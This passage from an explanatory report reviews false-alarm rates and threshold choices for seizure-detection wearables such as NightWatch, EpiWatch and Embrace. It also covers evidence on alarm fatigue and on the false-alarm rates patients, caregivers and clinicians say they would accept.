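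That evidence came from three phase 3 studies, with 880 seizures in 68 patients. The devices detected 90% to 96% of seizures and raised 0.2 to 0.7 false alarms per 24 hours. Over a year, that is 73 to 256 false alarms, or about 6 to 21 per seizure for a person who has one tonic-clonic seizure a month. The patients in the studies averaged 13 seizures each during monitoring, so a much larger share of their alarms would have been true.

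For other kinds of seizure, *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* quotes the working group as advising against clinical use of the devices then available. *Mixed Results for Wearable Device's Seizure Detection*, a summary of a recent Canadian study, illustrates why. Among 72 patients in an epilepsy monitoring unit, the Embrace2 wristband detected all 16 tonic-clonic seizures but missed every focal seizure that did not become tonic-clonic. Researchers are trying other signals for detecting such focal seizures. Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, ran a blinded, multicentre trial of a heart monitor for patients whose seizures change their heart rhythm.

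Pooled estimates give higher false-alarm rates than the guideline's three studies. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies and 1,269 patients, in which wearables detected 91% of tonic-clonic seizures. The overall false-alarm rate in that analysis was 2.1 per 24 hours, according to *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost*. This is three to ten times the rate in the phase 3 studies. *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices*, an update by Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio (2026), covers studies up to July 2025, including 31 of tonic-clonic seizures with 2,128 patients and 112,542 hours of monitoring, or about 53 hours per patient. Every study in the update used video-EEG as the reference, which for most patients means a few days in hospital.

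Movement sensors raise more false alarms in daily life than in hospital. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a prospective study of an Apple Watch algorithm whose settings the researchers fixed in advance. The algorithm detected all 19 tonic-clonic seizures in four monitoring units and all ten in daily life, though only three people had those ten. False alarms rose from 0.05 per 24 hours in the units to 0.13 in daily life, and precision fell from 68% to 22%.

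The extra false alarms, which came from the movements of daily life, explain only part of that fall in precision. The published figures imply that the algorithm raised about 9 false alarms in roughly 180 days of monitoring in hospital, and about 35 in 270 days outside. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at its hospital level, precision outside would still have dropped to a little over 40%, because seizures were only about a third as frequent there.

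According to *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised three wearables: Embrace (now sold as EpiMonitor), EpiWatch and NightWatch. NightWatch and a fourth product, EpiCare, have the European CE mark. Embrace2 received clearance based on results from controlled settings, according to the UK roadmap.

The most recent large claim is for EpiWatch, a smartwatch app. The American Academy of Neurology (2026) announced the study in May, and MedLink (2026) reports that the app missed only one of 47 tonic-clonic seizures and had 90% fewer false alarms than those reported for other devices. With 47 seizures, the true sensitivity could be as low as 89%, which is within the 76% to 94% range that the researchers give for competing devices. The app's implied false-alarm rate depends on which device it is compared with.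 A rate 90% below the pooled 2.1 a day would be one false alarm every five days, while 90% below 0.5 a day would be one every 20 days. EpiWatch Inc. paid for the study (OrthoAtlanta, *Smartwatch App Accurately Detects Major Epileptic Seizures*, 2026).

Developers sometimes offer a choice of operating points. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* reviews a prospective study of a wristband in 152 patients, who had 66 convulsive seizures in 429 days. In the standard mode, the wristband detected 92% of seizures in children and 94% in adults, with 1.26 and 0.57 false alarms a day. A stricter mode cut false alarms by 68% and still detected 95% of seizures across both groups. With only 66 seizures, each one changes the overall sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points, so the two modes are effectively equal in sensitivity. If this result holds elsewhere, most of the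 standard mode's false alarms could be avoided with almost no loss of detection.

### False alarms by hour of the night

False alarms at home also depend on the time of night. Shahbakhti, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring*, analysed alarms from NightWatch, an armband that measures movement and heart rate. The 65 children were aged 3 to 16 and had at least one major motor seizure a week at night. They wore the device for a median of 47 nights, at home or in residential care, while a camera recorded them. An alarm counted as true if the video showed a major motor seizure within three minutes of it.

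Between 19:00 and 09:00, the device raised 2,876 alarms, of which 742 were true (26%). That leaves 2,134 false alarms, or very roughly 0.7 a night for each child. The three hours from 06:00 to 09:00 had 30% of the false alarms, compared with the 21% that an even spread would give. The researchers report the ratio of false to true alarms for each hour relative to the average for the night. Converted back to plain ratios, the figures for the best and worst hours are these:

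| Time | False alarms per true alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00–21:00 | 1.9 | 34% |
| 21:00–22:00 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Whole night | 2.9 | 26% |
| 06:00–07:00 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 07:00–08:00 | 4.9 | 17% |
| 08:00–09:00 | 7.4 | 12% |

Shahbakhti and colleagues think the morning cluster of false alarms comes from children waking and moving about in bed. NightWatch stops alarms when the child is upright, so all of these false alarms came from children lying down.

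Elkan's cost formula explains why varying the cut-off on the raw signal could help. As long as the costs of a miss and a false alarm don't change, the device should sound whenever the probability of a seizure passes one fixed value. But the same burst of movement and rapid heartbeat is less likely to be a seizure at 08:00, when many children are stirring, than at 21:00, when most are in deep sleep. A device with a fixed cut-off therefore sounds at a lower probability of seizure in the morning than in the evening. Raising the cut-off as the child wakes would keep that probability the same.

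Even turning the alarm off completely from 06:00 to 09:00 would remove only about 640 false alarms, less than a third of the total. Judging by the hourly ratios, it would also silence between 90 and 135 true alarms, or 12% to 18% of them. A stricter threshold would do better, because it would remove the weakest alarms first. The study does not give the strength of each alarm, so it can't show how many seizures a stricter morning threshold would miss. The researchers say that any such change needs a prospective test first, because missing a seizure could be fatal.

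The harm from a false alarm may also vary with the time of day. A false alarm at 07:30 often reaches a parent who is already up, and the researchers point out that it may be less disruptive than one in the middle of the night. This is a reason to keep the morning threshold unchanged, even though more of the morning alarms are false.

If the threshold varies, it would be better to base it on whether the child is asleep than on the time of day. Children wake at different times, and a strict setting from 06:00 would give less protection to a child who sleeps until 08:00. The armband's signals might show whether the child is awake. Some of the false alarms may have been minor seizures that the researchers could not identify from video alone. Making the device ignore waking movements would not remove those alarms.

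The Dutch epilepsy charity EpilepsieNL and the Anna Teding van Berkhout foundation funded the study. NightWatch's maker, LivAssured, had no role in it, but one of the researchers has received fees from the company.

### Patients who correct their own detector

In October 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time* (2026) that patients' feedback had cut a seizure detector's false alarms by about 80%. The NIH-funded study at the University of Pennsylvania included 13 patients in an epilepsy monitoring unit. When the detector found a possible seizure, a phone app asked the patient whether it was real, and the researchers used the answers to retrain the detector for that patient. Yesil (2026) notes in *AI App Helps Patients Retrain Epilepsy Seizure Detectors* that the gains in the final paper, published in *Nature Medicine*,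 come from a simulation.

*An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* (Goldblum, Shi and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports a simulated reduction in the false-alarm rate, which no patient experienced. For safety, only the original detector ran while patients were in hospital. Afterwards, the researchers replayed each recording, retrained the model every three hours with the labels available by then, and tested it on the rest of the stay.

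The original detector raised a median of 0.58 false alarms an hour, or about 14 a day. Its median sensitivity was 83%, but in a quarter of the patients it detected at most 35% of seizures. Goldblum and colleagues say that better detectors exist, and that they chose these models partly because they needed little enough computation to run in real time. An 80% cut in false alarms is easier to achieve when a detector starts with 14 a day than when it starts with one.

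The original threshold probably contributed to that high starting rate. For the 11 patients with scalp electrodes, it was the average of the model's scores over a 400-second window plus 1.2 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, about 12% would exceed this threshold in any period, with or without a seizure. The program then added up the amounts by which successive scores exceeded the threshold, subtracted any shortfalls, and flagged a seizure when the running total reached 3. This removes brief peaks. But because the threshold is relative, it falls when the recording is quiet, and a modest rise that lasts long enough can still set off an alarm.

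The researchers tried several sources of labels:

| Source of labels | Patients | Change in false alarms over the stay | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients pressing the unit's ordinary seizure button | 13 | −77% | Unlikely (p = 0.001) |
| Patients answering the app | 6 | −76% | Possibly (p = 0.078) |

Either reduction would leave about three false alarms a day for someone who started with 14. The better-supported result comes from the button, which monitoring units already have, rather than from the conversations with the app that give the study its name. With labels from EEG technicians, and testing on later parts of each recording, false alarms fell by 87%. According to the announcement, the extra benefit of expert feedback was only 2%.

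Retraining did not reduce the number of missed seizures, and sensitivity stayed close to its original level. The researchers describe it as a recalibration that mainly removes false alarms. With so few patients, a modest loss of sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

The training labels treated every stretch of recording as non-seizure unless the patient had confirmed a seizure there, apart from detections that the patient left unanswered or marked as uncertain. If the original detector missed a seizure, the retrained model would learn from it as an example of normal activity. Patients often can't remember their seizures, and the answers of the six who used the app captured a median of 0% of their true seizures. The researchers reduced this risk by retraining only some layers of the network and penalising large departures from the original model.

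Raising the original model's threshold would have been simpler than retraining it and might have removed many of the same false alarms. On scalp recordings, the app asked patients about a detection only when the average probability during the event was at least 0.80 and the peak at least 0.95, and it sent no notifications between 21:00 and 08:00. Patients received 58 seizure alerts, or roughly one a day each, compared with 14 false alarms a day from the unfiltered detector. They confirmed 9, rejected 22, were unsure about 10 and left the rest unanswered. Comparing the retrained model with the original at a stricter threshold, with both set to the same sensitivity, would show how much the feedback itself adds.

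### How close the thresholds came to matching

None of these studies describes using prevalence matching. The newborn trial fixed its threshold to keep false alarms rare, Clarity's alert follows from the definition of an emergency, and the Pennsylvania detector used recent scores. Still, a matched threshold flags as much seizure activity as actually occurs, so the published counts show how far some devices were from matching. The units differ between rows, and the number of Apple Watch alarms is calculated from the device's precision.

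| Device | True amount | Amount flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn algorithm at 0.5, earlier stored recordings | 80 minutes per baby | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| Apple Watch algorithm, monitoring units | 19 seizures | 28 alarms | 1.5 |
| Clarity 6.0 at 90% burden | 20 patients | 36 patients | 1.8 |
| Apple Watch algorithm, daily life | 10 seizures | 45 alarms | 4.5 |
| NightWatch, children at night | 742 seizures or more | 2,876 alarms | 3.9 or less |

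The newborn algorithm's threshold happened to be close to prevalence-matched, at least in babies who had seizures. The algorithm missed many seizures, but this was easier to accept because the babies also had continuous EEG and nurses nearby, and many had repeated seizures, which gave the algorithm several chances to alert someone.

The other devices all raise more alarms than there are seizures, as expected when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The two Apple Watch rows come from the same algorithm with the same settings, so a threshold that was fairly close to matching in hospital was far from it at home. Matching at home would allow only ten alarms in about 270 days of wear. This would remove most of the 35 false alarms, but each one left would replace an alarm for a real convulsion. For someone who sleeps alone, as the guideline assumes, that is a poor trade unless false alarms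 are so frequent that people stop responding to them.

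## Surveys and response studies: what false alarms do to staff, patients and families

Frequent false alarms probably make people respond less, but the direct evidence is limited and very little of it comes from seizure alarms. There is more evidence on how many false alarms people say they would accept. When Dutch parents had to choose between missed seizures and false alarms, most wanted a more sensitive threshold than prevalence matching would give. Their answers don't support a single limit for everyone, such as 0.5 false alarms a day.

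### The claim that 72% to 99% of alarms are false

Articles on alarm fatigue often say that 72% to 99% of hospital alarms are false, but they don't all count the same alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* repeats 72% as the share of alarms that are false. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives 85% to 99%, but includes alarms that are correct but clinically insignificant.

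Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, collected 24 original studies, 23 of them each conducted in a single hospital. They looked for the share of alarms that were actionable, meaning that they warranted special attention or treatment. An alarm could be non-actionable because the reading was wrong, or because it was correct but unimportant.

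| Setting | Actionable | Not actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | under 1% to 26% | 74% to over 99% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% | 64% to 80% |
| Recovery unit, adults and children | 17% | 83% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% | 87% to 97% |
| Children's ward | 1% | 99% |

The upper end of the popular range fits several of these studies. In one emergency department, only 0.2% of 1,762 heart-monitor alarms were actionable, and in an intensive care unit that counted heart, blood pressure and oxygen alarms, 3% of 3,665 were. The lower end is close to the 74% for adult intensive care, but the share of alarms that needed no action was lower on some adult wards. It would be more accurate to say that 64% to over 99% of alarms needed no action.

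These alarms all came from monitors of heart rhythm, blood pressure, oxygen and similar signals, not from seizure detectors. Many such alarms are brief. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Requiring a minimum duration before an alarm sounds, as many seizure detectors already do, would silence most of them.

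*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports 150 to 400 alarms per patient during a nurse's shift. A seizure detector with nine false alarms a day would add little to that number, but someone would have to check the patient and the EEG each time.

### Response times in hospital

In psychology experiments, people who hear many false alarms quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond more slowly, according to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015). The evidence from hospitals is weaker. Paine and colleagues found only two studies that tested whether nurses with more alarms took longer to respond.

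On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. This study found no link between response time and false alarms in particular. The second study, by Bonafide and colleagues, found that nurses in a children's hospital took longer to respond when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Paine and colleagues also list a study of a cardiac care unit, where nurses responded more slowly when their patients were sicker and a smaller share of the alarms were valid.

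These studies observed ordinary work, so they can't fully separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of being busy. A patient who sets off many alarms often needs more care, which leaves the nurse less time to respond.

Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children (*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, 2017). In 551 hours there were 11,745 alarms, or about 21 an hour, and only 50 were actionable. Becker's Hospital Review reported a median response time of 10.4 minutes (*Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*). Such a delay would be dangerous during a prolonged seizure, which becomes an emergency after five minutes.

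But nurses responded faster to important alarms. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's account of its research on response times gives an average of under one minute for actionable alarms. Nurses can therefore respond slowly to thousands of unimportant alarms and still respond quickly to the few that matter, if they can tell them apart. None of these studies shows how nurses would respond to a seizure alarm that is usually wrong.

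Response time also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, so tiredness matters as well as the number of alarms. Training may help a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed a response as ineffective if an intensive care nurse silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off an alarm without investigating the cause. The share of ineffective responses fell from 61% before training to 53% after.

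### Who gets up at night

*How often do caregivers attend their child* (Bosch, Leijten and Thijs, 2025) used video from a trial of the NightWatch armband to check whether a caregiver approached the child within 15 minutes of a seizure alarm at home. The study covered 461 true alarms from 31 children and a sample of 311 false ones.

Caregivers attended 64% of all true alarms, but the median attendance rate per child was 100%, so most of the unattended true alarms must have come from a minority of families with many alarms. The median attendance rate for false alarms was 50%. Nine caregivers attended every alarm, true or false, and two attended none.

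Caregivers were much more likely to come when the seizure made a sound (odds ratio 7.7), and many may have used sound to recognise false alarms without getting up. They were less likely to come if the child had frequent seizures. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could experience of seizures that end safely without help. To show fatigue, a study would have to find that caregivers respond to fewer true alarms after more false ones. Shahbakhti and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they knew of no study of what determines alarm fatigue in users of seizure detectors.

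If false alarms make caregivers less likely to respond, the size of that effect matters for the threshold, because an alarm helps only if somebody comes. Suppose a device detects 90% of seizures and caregivers attend 64% of the true alarms, so that somebody reaches the child in 58% of seizures. A stricter threshold that detected only 80% of seizures would do better if fewer false alarms raised attendance above 72%.

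### How many false alarms people say they would accept

Van de Vel, Smets and colleagues asked 20 patients, 114 caregivers and 21 doctors what they wanted from a detector (*Automated non-EEG based seizure detection*, 2016). Most patients and caregivers wanted it to detect every seizure, and on average they accepted one false alarm per seizure, or one a week if the patient was seizure-free. The doctors were satisfied with 90% detection but accepted only one false alarm a month to two a week, depending on how often the patient had seizures.

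Other surveys found a similar range. *Users' perspectives and preferences on using wearables in epilepsy* (Hadady, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that accepted rates ranged from one or two false alarms a week to one or two a month, and that patients expected a sensitivity of at least 90%.

Van Westrhenen, Wijnen and Thijs (2022), in *Parental preferences for seizure detection devices*, criticise earlier surveys for asking about sensitivity and false alarms separately, which lets people ask for a device that nobody can build. They offered parents of children with epilepsy six combinations of the two, from a device that misses half of all seizures but never gives a false alarm to one that catches every seizure but whose alarms are false five times out of six. The online questionnaire used each child's seizure frequency to convert these options into missed seizures and false alarms per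 day, week, month or year.

Of the 55 parents who answered this question, 29% chose 80% sensitivity with 50% precision and 24% chose 90% sensitivity with 33% precision, a difference of only three parents. Parents who had used a detector did not choose differently from those who hadn't.

### The exchange rate in the parents' answers

The next table converts the six options into counts for 100 seizures. The last column shows how many false alarms each option adds per extra seizure detected, compared with the row above.

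| Sensitivity | Precision | Missed seizures | False alarms | Added false alarms per extra seizure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 0 | |
| 60% | 83% | 40 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 67% | 30 | 35 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 50% | 20 | 80 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 33% | 10 | 180 | 10 |
| 100% | 17% | 0 | 500 | 32 |

A parent who chose 80% was willing to accept 4.5 false alarms for each extra seizure caught, but not 10, so for that parent a missed seizure is as bad as between 4.5 and 10 false alarms. For a parent who chose 90%, the range is 10 to 32.

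The third option is almost prevalence-matched, with 30 misses and 35 false alarms. Choosing it implies a rate between 2.3 and 4.5. So the two most popular choices give missed seizures more weight than matching does. For a parent who preferred 80%, matching would prevent about 45 false alarms per 100 seizures but miss ten more of those seizures.

The gap is less clear in the theoretical example, where matching implied about four false positives per miss at 1% prevalence and about ten at 0.1%, which is close to what the largest group of parents chose. But those figures are for windows rather than whole seizures and alarms, and they depend on the detector, so comparing options within the survey is safer.

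Parents of children with fewer seizures tended to choose higher sensitivity and accept lower precision (r = −0.32). Van Westrhenen and colleagues suggest that for a child with many seizures, even fairly precise alarms are a substantial burden. The design of the question could also have contributed. The options kept precision the same whatever the seizure frequency, so a parent whose child had one seizure a year could choose perfect detection with only five false alarms a year. Real devices don't offer that combination; even EpiWatch, with one false alarm every 12.4 days according to HealthDay's *EpiWatch app has high sensitivity for detecting tonic clonic seizures* (2026), would produce about 29 a year.

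### Is there an accepted limit?

Rehman and Mun (2026), in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol*, call 0.5 false alarms a day "the clinically acceptable rate" and test their detector against it. Near this claim they cite reviews of detection algorithms, but no survey of patients, families or staff. The evidence for the limits mentioned earlier, one a day for wearable EEG and one every two hours for newborns, is just as weak.

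The surveys suggest that tolerance for false alarms depends on how often a person has seizures. The table compares the most popular choice in the Dutch survey with a fixed limit of 0.5 false alarms a day.

| Seizure frequency | False alarms at the parents' most popular choice | False alarms per seizure at 0.5 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.8 a day | 0.5 |
| One a week | 0.8 a week | 3.5 |
| One a month | 0.8 a month | 15 |
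| One a year | 0.8 a year | 183 |

The fixed limit is stricter than the parents' choice for a child with daily seizures and far too lenient for one with monthly seizures. The doctors in the 2016 survey would also have rejected it, since the most they allowed was two false alarms a week, which is below 0.3 a day. The limit falls within the 0.2 to 0.7 a day that wearables achieved in the phase 3 studies, so it may reflect what devices can do more than what people will accept.

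### Lost sleep and abandoned devices

Van Andel, Leijten and colleagues (2015) point out in *What Makes a Good Home-Based Nocturnal Seizure Detector?* that a false alarm at night may wake both the patient and the caregiver. At NightWatch's rate of very roughly 0.7 false alarms a night and the median attendance rate of 50%, a caregiver would get up for a false alarm about every third night, and would probably wake on other nights without getting up.

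The effect of seizure detectors on anxiety varies. Hadady, Robinson and colleagues describe two studies in which most users said that a detector reduced their anxiety about unexpected seizures, and another in which a third of caregivers said that false alarms increased theirs. Teenagers with a smartwatch detector had frequent false alarms, and some began to ignore them. Several studies that measured quality of life with formal tests found no significant change.

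Hadady, Klivényi and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world user experience with seizure detection wearable devices in the home environment*, surveyed 242 users, 38 of whom had stopped using their device. Eighteen of the 38 blamed too many false alarms and ten blamed missed seizures. These counts may understate the problem of missed seizures, because families notice every false alarm that wakes them but may never learn of a seizure that both they and the device missed.

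In hospital, a false alarm can also lead to unnecessary drugs. The best evidence is the newborn trial, which found an increase in inappropriate drug treatment among babies without seizures, but that increase could be due to chance.

### The risk of a missed convulsion

*Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues, 2021), a joint guideline, reports that sudden unexpected death in epilepsy was 27 times as likely in people who had a tonic-clonic seizure in the past year. The risk was 67 times as high in those who had at least one such seizure a year and did not share a bedroom. Other types of seizure carried no excess risk. Missing a tonic-clonic seizure in someone who sleeps alone is therefore much more serious than missing the average seizure, and weighing every missed seizure equally against false alarms hides this difference.

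These ratios identify the people at greatest risk, but they don't show how many deaths an alarm would prevent. People who share a bedroom may differ in other ways from those who sleep alone, and according to the guideline, it is uncertain whether alarms meaningfully benefit patients. Two surveys reported benefits, but neither had a comparison group. In the survey of 242 users, 30% of patients reportedly had fewer injuries because of the alarms. Bryson's *Nighttime monitoring devices used often by Dravet caregivers* describes a German survey of families of children with Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. At least 75% used a monitor at night, and most of those said it had helped them avert a critical event.

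Seizures can go unnoticed even in a specialist unit. *Identifying Barriers to Care in the Pediatric Acute Seizure Care Pathway* reports that bedside observers in one such unit reduced the share of unrecognised seizures from 33% to 15%.

Paine and colleagues report that in a randomised trial of blood oxygen monitors, a stricter alarm threshold of 85% instead of 90% reduced alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen.

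### People the surveys miss

Most parents who completed the Dutch questionnaire had never used a detector, so they were guessing how they would feel after months of interrupted sleep. The questionnaire took about 45 minutes, and van Westrhenen and colleagues suspect that parents with the heaviest burden of care didn't have time to finish it. Those parents might also be the ones most affected by another false alarm. The survey did not include nurses or adults with epilepsy who live alone.

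Surveys of current users have the opposite problem, because people who gave up their device have less reason to answer. Hadady, Klivényi and colleagues recruited some participants through two manufacturers' user lists, and they warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. NightWatch users in their survey reported a median of 0.1 false alarms a night, about a seventh of the average rate in the Dutch video recordings. Selective responses may explain only part of the difference, because the children in those recordings had severe epilepsy and a median is usually lower than an average when a few people have very high rates.
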